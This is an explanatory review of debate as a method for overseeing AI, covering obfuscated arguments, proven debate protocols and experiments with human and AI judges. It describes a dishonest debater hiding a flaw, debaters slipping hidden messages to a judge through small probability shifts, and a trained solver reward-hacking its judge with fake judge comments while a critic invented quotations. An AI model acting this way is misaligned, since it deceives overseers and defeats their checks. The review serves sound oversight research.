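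If q is 1,000 and all the intervals seem equally likely, the opponent has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false claim. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen interval into 1,000 smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again. The square root has 309 digits, so they need about 103 rounds to reach a single number. The opponent has to guess right every time, because after one wrong guess, everything the dishonest debater says about the chosen interval is true. The judge finally divides RSA-2048 by one number, finds a remainder, and sides with the dishonest debater.

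Barnes and Christiano do not think that this particular trick would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard, which would explain why the debater could not name the interval. They worried more about the physics arguments because they could find no similar difference there.

### Three problems that look alike

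An obfuscated argument differs from a text that is merely too long for the judge. Length does little harm when the opponent knows where to look for the mistake. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about one logical step. The judge checks only that step. If it is sound, the first debater cannot move on to another, because it has committed to where the first mistake is. The judge may still have trouble with a step full of unfamiliar words.

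With an obfuscated argument, more reading time would not help the judge in the same way. The judge could read all 1,000 claims about RSA-2048 in an afternoon and still not know which one was false. The only general remedy is to expand every branch, and there are too many branches to do that.

An argument may also be entirely true but impossible for anyone to write out in full. An AI might solve a problem in a few steps using patterns it learned in training that no person could check directly. Someone could in principle break each step down into smaller ones that people can judge. But the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the result could be too long even for the AI to produce, perhaps as long as all the text in its training data.

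Recursion seems like a good way to avoid this problem. Suppose the AI's solution has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to explain in terms a person can check. The full explanation would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the debater writes the first 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the debater explains only that one, so the debater writes 2,000 steps in total.

Debate can avoid writing out a million-step argument only if the opponent picks the right step to challenge. A dishonest debater can choose steps whose truth neither side can work out, and the opponent then needs an explanation of every one, which means writing out the million steps after all. Some later protocols prevent such obfuscated arguments by requiring debaters to write everything out, but then debate works only for arguments short enough to write.

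### Has anyone reproduced this with language models?

Apparently no controlled test has yet shown that language models produce obfuscated arguments in debate. The closest attempt, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained small Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on a protocol designed to resist obfuscation. One model split claims about a long passage into subclaims, and the other estimated how likely each subclaim was to be true.

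Neither model learned much. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the probability estimates stayed near 50% even though the estimating model was given the passage. The debates were also too shallow to produce the deep trees of subclaims in which a flaw is hardest to find. Guan and Hou say that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their result suggests that these debates are hard to train, at least with small models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a capable model would succeed in hiding a flaw.

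In 2025, as part of a research agenda, the British government's AI Security Institute asked in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use the tactic. No such dataset seems to have appeared. Researchers have released other material for debate experiments, including Elasky and Nakasako's BigCodeBench+, but it does not seem aimed at this problem.

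A good dataset would be difficult to build. Researchers need to know that each argument contains a flaw and that the opposing model cannot find it. If they plant the flaw themselves, a strong model may spot it. A dataset that is hard enough for this year's models may be too easy for next year's, although the dishonest debater will also have improved and can choose harder subclaims.

People who work on debate take the problem very seriously, despite the lack of tests. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the answer a full examination would. The direct evidence that debaters can use such arguments outside mathematics still comes mostly from a few people arguing about physics.

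## How can a debate be decided by checking only a small part?

Since 2024, theorists have published several sets of debate rules, called protocols, that let a judge reach the correct decision by checking only a tiny part of a long argument. They prove that the protocols work, but only under certain conditions, and those conditions determine which arguments a debate can handle.

### Writing out every step

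Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 2^30 steps, a little over a billion. In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes down the result of every step. The opponent either accepts the calculation or identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits (zeros and ones) the judge has to read. They break the calculation into elementary steps called gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the gates connect. The judge reads the opponent's gate number, which takes 30 bits, and then the three bits that the first debater wrote for that gate's inputs and output. If an AND gate has inputs of 1 and 1 but an output of 0, the first debater loses.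 For a calculation with s gates, the judge reads at most this many bits:

log2(s) + 3

A calculation with 2^30 gates requires checking only 33 bits, and doubling its length adds one more. An honest first debater is safe because the opponent has no wrong gate to point to. A dishonest one must have written a wrong value at some gate, since correct values at every gate would lead to the correct result.

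Solving some problems in PSPACE would take far too many steps to write down. For these, the debaters first hold a debate of manageable length under the 2018 rules. The first debater then writes out the steps the judge would take to score that debate, and the opponent points to one of them. If scoring the debate would have taken a billion steps, the judge reads only 33 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this method covers all of PSPACE and slightly more, and that the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

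No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach only about a million different places across all the possible values of those bits. If the right answer can depend on any of a million bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so 20 bits is roughly the minimum. Letting the judge choose places at random lowers that minimum by at most three bits.

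These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This matters a great deal for the PSPACE result, which relies on the 2018 debate, but hardly at all for a calculation with a billion gates, which one ordinary computer could write out and another could check. The count of bits also leaves out how much the debaters write. Every gate follows a fixed rule, so the judge never has to decide whether a study is sound or a contract clause is fair.

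### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen presented in 2024, allows for human judgment and lets an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

One debater still writes out the whole argument, the opponent points to a step, and the judge checks that step, but some steps are now questions for people to answer. The theory treats people as an oracle, a black box that answers any question but that nobody can look inside. The debaters predict the answers from what they learned in training, and only the judge asks actual people. The number of questions the judge must ask does not grow with the length of the argument.

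One intended use of debate is training an AI system to draft contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying lawyers to read every practice draft would be far too expensive. In a debate, the opponent challenges one passage as wrong, and the lawyers read only that passage. After training, users trust a draft if the opponent raises no objection, so nobody has to read even one passage to check it.

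People often disagree about questions of judgment, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and wants any study with a clear flaw left out. The first debater leaves out one study and claims that a person would see the flaw with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, the judge asks many people, and the first debater wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw.

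In this version, the judge needs a number of human ratings proportional to K², where K measures how far small errors can add up. If no judgment's probability is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer is off by at most Kε.

Even with K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million ratings to detect an error of 1/600 in a stated probability, as the protocol requires. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this a lot, but measuring anything that precisely takes a large sample. K can also be as large as the number of steps in the argument, but the protocol stops saving work once K reaches roughly the square root of that number.

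Doubly-efficient debate rules out obfuscated arguments because the opponent can check all the steps in about the time it took to write them. But the first debater must produce an argument that a person could, in principle, check from beginning to end. An AI programmer, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works and answer every objection in advance.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

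In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate, which avoids writing out the whole argument, and made the opponent's job easier. In prover-estimator debate, the first debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

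The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it is right, and loses the same amount if it is wrong. In the last round, the person's judgment reveals the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its answers about the subclaims. If the estimator called a claim 90% likely but its answers about the subclaims imply only 40%, the prover can gain from the contradiction. The rewards and penalties grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for anything the prover lost earlier.

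To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose the prover splits a false claim into q subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which, as in the primality example. The estimator can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being the false one. If q is 1,000, it gives each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true while still maintaining that the main claim is false. The prover has to choose one subclaim and almost always chooses a true one, so the estimator's error is 0.1 of a percentage point. If the prover repeats the trick, the next error is at most one in a million. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find, whereas under the old rules it would have won.

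But a dishonest estimator can use the same answer against a true claim. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true and the claim needs every one of them. The estimator says that one is false but that it cannot tell which. Each of its probabilities is again off by only 0.1 of a percentage point, so an honest prover can show only a tiny error in any one of them.

An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. If the main claim requires all 1,000 subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000, because an error of 0.001 in each can lower the main claim's probability from 1 to 0. If it requires only a majority of them to be true, and far more than half are, ρ is small.

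The 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes them as authors. The mistaken definition used the probability of each subclaim given others, and the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability. In the example of 1,000 subclaims, the estimator gives the last subclaim a 99.9% probability of being true overall, but must give it a probability of zero if the other 999 are true.

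After d rounds of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256. A prover that answers only some questions correctly has an expected reward of at most 1/256 times the fraction it answers correctly, plus a small amount that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. Honesty therefore brings a higher expected reward, but the difference is small, and detecting it in training would take many debates.

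The protocol is useful only if the argument is stable, because otherwise an honest prover may lose. Its protection against false claims does not depend on stability, because a dishonest prover gains nothing on average either way.

That protection holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can't rely on it for any particular answer. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's, so in practice developers would have to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

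The computation required in the proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and a 90-digit number for 99. A more efficient estimator might need much less computation, but the theorem is practical only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts.

The proof also shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't give a usable way to build one, because the construction requires the true answers at every stage. Training would have to produce such an estimator another way, and it did not do so for the small models that Guan and Hou trained.

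The two debaters must also have similar knowledge. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes both can use the same knowledge, as two copies of one model could. He expected a stronger prover to find arguments that a weaker estimator could not defend against.

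### Sampling the subclaims

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which the opponent needs no knowledge of the subject. It works like this:

1. The debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. These answers must lead to the debater's claim.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit set in advance, the debater loses immediately.
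3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debater splits that subclaim, and the process repeats.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the one subclaim that remains. The debater wins if it gave the same answer as the person.

Suppose a debater claims that most sound papers on a question support some conclusion, because two-thirds of all the papers are sound and support it. If the claim is false, the debater has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If the opponent picks a paper at random from the two-thirds, the chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1 in 4. The sensitivity is the inverse of that chance, 4.

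With exactly 99 papers, the figures come out slightly different because 50 papers make a majority:

| The debater's argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 support it, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
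| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 must support it | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If the limit is 4, the debater can use only the first two arguments.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if the debater's answers to all of them were wrong. The opponent gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each block add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this. In the second row of the table, each of the 66 supporting papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have a weight of zero, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

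The opponent draws each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, which is at most ρ. If the main claim is false, the debater's wrong answers form a block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That block has weight at least 1, so the opponent draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights can be unequal. If the argument about 66 papers also depended on one essential fact, the opponent would give that fact a weight of 1, and the sensitivity would rise from 3.9 to 4.9. A debater can therefore rely on a few essential points, but not dozens.

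Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument in prover-estimator debate is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

Suppose the debate has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4. To catch a lie, the opponent has to draw a wrong answer at every level, which has a probability of at least (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64, in each run of the debate. If the judge repeats the debate 190 times, the chance that a lie goes uncaught in every run is at most (63/64)^190, or about 5%. An honest debater with a stable argument wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim.

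If the debater splits each claim into 99 parts at each of three levels, the complete argument has 99^3 = 970,299 claims at the bottom. People have to judge about 190 of them, or fewer than one in 5,000. If the argument needed all 99 parts at every level, each run might have only one chance in 970,299 of catching a lie. It would then take about 2.9 million runs to have a 95% chance of catching it, three times as much work as checking every bottom claim once.

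This protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. It works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The opponent's job is now so mechanical that the protocol may not need an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that this is sometimes possible. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. In their protocol, a single AI system proves its result to a judge, who spot-checks some of the oracle's answers. This works if the result would stay the same even with a small share of the oracle's answers wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity.

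Their protocol requires everyone to agree on the whole calculation in advance, whereas the debater in the October protocol can decide how to split a claim during the debate. Even so, the two results suggest that an opponent's skill at finding flaws matters much less once an argument has to be stable.

### Why the number of checks cannot fall much further

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of answers anyone has to check. Suppose each of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every bottom claim asks a different question. To reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, a checker needs at least this many answers from the oracle:

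(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

With three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 answers (0.9 × 4³). The protocol uses about 190, so a better one could cut that number by at most about two-thirds. If the argument needs all 99 parts at every level, the minimum rises to about 873,000.

The proof compares a situation in which the debater's claim is true with one in which a few of the bottom answers are different, just enough to make the claim false. A sensitive argument has many such sets of answers, and a checker that looks at only a few answers will nearly always miss at least one set entirely. If the two situations differ only in that set, the checker has the same evidence in both and gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

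The lower bound is consistent with a judge who reads only 33 bits, because it counts every answer that the opponent and the judge look up between them, and an opponent with unlimited computing power can find the flaw by itself. If an argument is fragile, a protocol can move the work of checking it from people to machines but can't eliminate that work. In the example with 970,299 bottom claims, doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human work to a single judgment, but the opponent would then have to check every claim.

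The bound also assumes that a checker can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. A checker that can read a calculation's code can use much stronger methods, but human judgment has no readable code.

A more promising possibility is to use what the debaters already understand. Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters know a subject well enough to tell quickly which branch contains a flaw. The judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments. The October protocol does not use such knowledge, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the opponent's abilities could help beat the bound.

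### True arguments that lose

Many correct arguments are fragile. One wrong step can make a mathematical proof fail. Contracts were the main example for doubly-efficient debate, but some of them are fragile too, because every comma matters. Under the stability rules, an honest debater with a fragile argument loses unless it can find a sturdier one for the same conclusion.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it solved the examples in her original post on obfuscated arguments, because a protocol that rejects both honest and obfuscated long arguments does not tell them apart. She is right, but the protocol is still progress because an obfuscated argument for a false claim no longer wins.

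Nobody knows how many true claims have a stable argument, so it is unclear how much this matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be common in empirical science and law, where people often weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence. They suggest handling mathematics separately, by making debaters supply proofs that a computer can check. A long argument that relies on human judgment and fails if one step is wrong also deserves distrust, because small doubts about each step add up.

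A debater can sometimes make a fragile argument more stable by adding evidence. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic judgment. The method takes a majority vote among the pieces, so a few mistakes do not change the result.

However, independence is hard to establish. Ten papers that rely on the same faulty data are little better than one, and someone who reads all ten may not notice that they share it. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that asking the judge more questions cannot verify that evidence is independent.

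### What if the judge makes mistakes?

The October protocol assumes that a person always judges the last subclaim correctly. If people instead got 1% of these judgments wrong at random, an honest debater would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs. A judge who rejects a claim after one loss would therefore reject most true claims.

The judge could instead count the losses. With random mistakes in both directions, an honest debater would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. The judge would need about 800 runs to tell them apart with 95% reliability, still far fewer than 970,299 judgments.

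Repetition doesn't help if people make the same mistake every time. A dishonest debater could split its claim so that the false parts are ones people tend to misjudge. When a reader raised this problem of systematic bias in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving called it a big issue. He explained that debate is a faster way of doing a very large evaluation by people. If their bias would spoil the full evaluation, a faster version won't necessarily be any safer.

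Mistaken verdicts can also damage training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. It constructs problems that the best deterministic learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes any learner makes grows in proportion to d × k. With d = 10, each wrong verdict could therefore cause about ten mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, the long-run error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong feedback. The constructed problems are worst cases, so real training may go better.

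### Steering a judge with true claims

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe wins, but chooses evidence that also suggests the cause was neglected maintenance, a question the judge wasn't asked to decide.

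A debater can pass on a hidden message whenever it has several correct answers to choose from. Suppose it must find any one marked item in a list, and both halves of the list contain some. It can convey the message by favouring one half, and every answer it gives will still be correct.

Holland and colleagues measure a subtler version of this in the doubly-efficient protocol with probabilities. The debater shifts all its stated probabilities slightly up or down, depending on a secret yes-or-no fact. With K = 1, it can shift each one by up to 1/2,400 and still win about as often as before. No single probability is far enough off to give the opponent a reason to object. But the shifts add up, and the transcript's information about the secret fact grows in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift.

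With shifts this small, it would take millions of rounds to reveal most of the secret, so this method poses little risk in a short debate. Choosing which true facts about a bridge to present could influence a judge much sooner.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object when the stated probabilities lean consistently in one direction over many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this would catch a steady shift of about 1/15,000, but the judge would have to check all 10,000 rounds instead of one. The objection would not stop a debater that states every probability accurately but chooses which true facts to mention.

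## What have experiments shown about judges who cannot check everything?

The theorems assume that the judge answers small questions correctly, or at least without a consistent bias. Experiments measure how often human and AI judges choose the correct answer. Researchers need questions with known answers, so they usually create the judge's disadvantage artificially, by hiding a text from the judge or using a weak AI model in that role.

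### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test based on long texts. People with unlimited time answer its hard questions correctly, but most people given 45 seconds with the text do not. In a hidden-source experiment, the debaters can read the text, but the judge sees only the question, the possible answers and what the debaters write or quote.

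The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew the texts to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not make judges more accurate. The team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

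*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with stronger debaters and longer exchanges. The study recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotes, which were highlighted so the judge knew they were exact. Together, the two debaters could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round in certified quotes. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

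Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, the usual comparison, in which one expert argues for an answer that is right half the time and nobody argues back. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. In just over half of the wrong decisions in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent who had read the same story could have quoted. But in 46% of the wrong decisions in debate, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or passage. When GPT-4 debated in place of people, debate did no better than consultancy.

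A few months later, stronger models debated well enough to help judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models debate the same kind of question and tested both human and AI judges.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
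| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | At least 89% (expected) | 92.5% |

The figure for people who read the whole story is an estimate based on other readers' results on the test. If it is about right, people learned nearly as much from a debate of at most 900 words as they would have from the story.

In this experiment, a program compared each of the debaters' quotations with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This check needs no understanding of the text, so it would work just as well on a million pages. But a debater can accurately quote a character who is lying, and the program will mark the quotation as verified. The opponent then has to find the later passage that exposes the lie, which is fairly easy in a short story and could be very hard in a million pages.

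Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because debaters defending the right answer gained more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

That is encouraging for debate, but truth may have less of an advantage outside it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people of truths and falsehoods about equally well when those people had little confidence in their own answers. Truth also had a smaller advantage with AI persuaders than with human ones. The persuaders faced no opposing debater, so the setup resembles consultancy, and the results are a further reason to want an opponent. They also suggest that a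 judge who knows little about a subject should not expect the truth to sound more convincing.

### When the judge can see the answer

In a hidden-source experiment, debaters may help by passing on facts that the judge lacks. It is harder to help a judge who has all the material but cannot tell whether the reasoning is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, but the gains were smaller when nothing was hidden from the judge.

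*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who cannot check everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer and there was no critic.

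The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a debate could plausibly fail this way, with the judge competently summarising two opposing speeches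 without finding out which is true.

The critic's first message produced the whole gain. In the three successful pairs, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time, and the judges were about as accurate as the critic. Relying on the critic was safe here because it was free to agree or disagree and had no assigned falsehood to defend. A judge who follows a critic this closely would have much less protection against one trying to mislead it.

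### Training a model against a critic

The experiments so far test whether debate helps a judge reach a better verdict. Using debate to train AI systems is harder, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses over many thousands of attempts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the solver received a reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the solver criticised each solution before the judge decided, and received a larger reward when the judge accepted the solution less often. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only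 to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more because nobody could tell when to stop training on a task without known answers.

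This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Even at 150 words, it sometimes used bold text and emphatic language to win. The limits kept the contest balanced but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. The team thinks debate training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

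The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to argue for the truth. They first rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. They then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. This is a problem for debate in general, since an honest debater can find the flaw and still fail to persuade the judge.

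The critic behaved worse when the researchers made the judge much weaker by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic mostly bluffed and often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals therefore seem to matter more for very weak judges in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. A quotation checker like Khan's would presumably have caught the invented quotations.

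### Letting the two sides agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method in which models cooperate instead of competing. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In their method, disagreement resolution, the two models look for the specific point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. After at most five turns, a weak model reads the discussion and decides. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

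Averaged over all the tests, judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading each model's independent arguments, 49.2% after debate, and 19.6% without any help. Exactly one of the two answers was always right, so a coin toss between them would have scored 50%, and the debates did not help these judges decide which of the two to believe.

In disagreement resolution, the two models mostly made the decision instead of the judge. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Roughly a third of the discussions must have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so always using its answer would have been slightly more accurate than the discussion, but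 an overseer would first have to know which model was better.

Disagreement resolution also assumes that the models are honestly looking for the truth. Jiang and colleagues argue that a dishonest model would be equally dangerous in debate. That seems too pessimistic, because an honest opponent in a debate has a reason to keep objecting. In disagreement resolution, the dishonest model can persuade its opponent to drop the objection, and the judge then hears both models recommend the same wrong answer. The method looks most useful for honest systems that make different mistakes, rather than for supervising a system that may be lying.

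### Human judges, AI judges and panels

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

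Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judging from the percentages, only about 90 of the 507 people were in this debate condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result is still useful because these judges knew less than the debaters without anyone hiding a text from them. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

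Combining people's verdicts helped. When the researchers grouped participants' answers and gave more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Discussing the debate in small groups after reading it made no difference for other participants, who were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

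Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It improved GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate added little new information and could confuse them.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. The researchers told some judges on each panel to start from a true belief and others from a false one. Going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. On panels of identical models, outnumbered judges switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did help mixed panels of seven, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges differed in both underlying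 model and assigned personality, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### Could an AI read everything for the judge?

If an AI system could reliably read a huge record and find what matters, the judge might not need the debaters to choose passages. The best systems can now take in very long documents, but they are still less accurate when the relevant page is one of hundreds.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, tested nine models on 1,452 questions about real reports, manuals and research papers. A third of the questions concerned single-page charts. The documents for the rest averaged about 100 pages in the full collection, and the longest had 1,798. Each model answered with only the pages that people had marked as containing the evidence, with three pages chosen by a search tool, and with the whole document. The models read long documents in batches and then combined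 what they had found. Five of the nine models show the range:

| Model | Marked pages only | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |

Only three models, all recent and strong, did clearly better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages. They gained 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer ones. Five other models did worse with the whole document. Every model did best when someone had already found the right pages.

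These numbers reflect two kinds of error. The strongest models lost few points from using retrieval when the search tool found all the marked pages, but lost 35 to 39 points when it missed one. The two Gemini models often failed even when they had every marked page. In 87% of those errors, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A judge who checked only that the cited page existed would have missed these errors.

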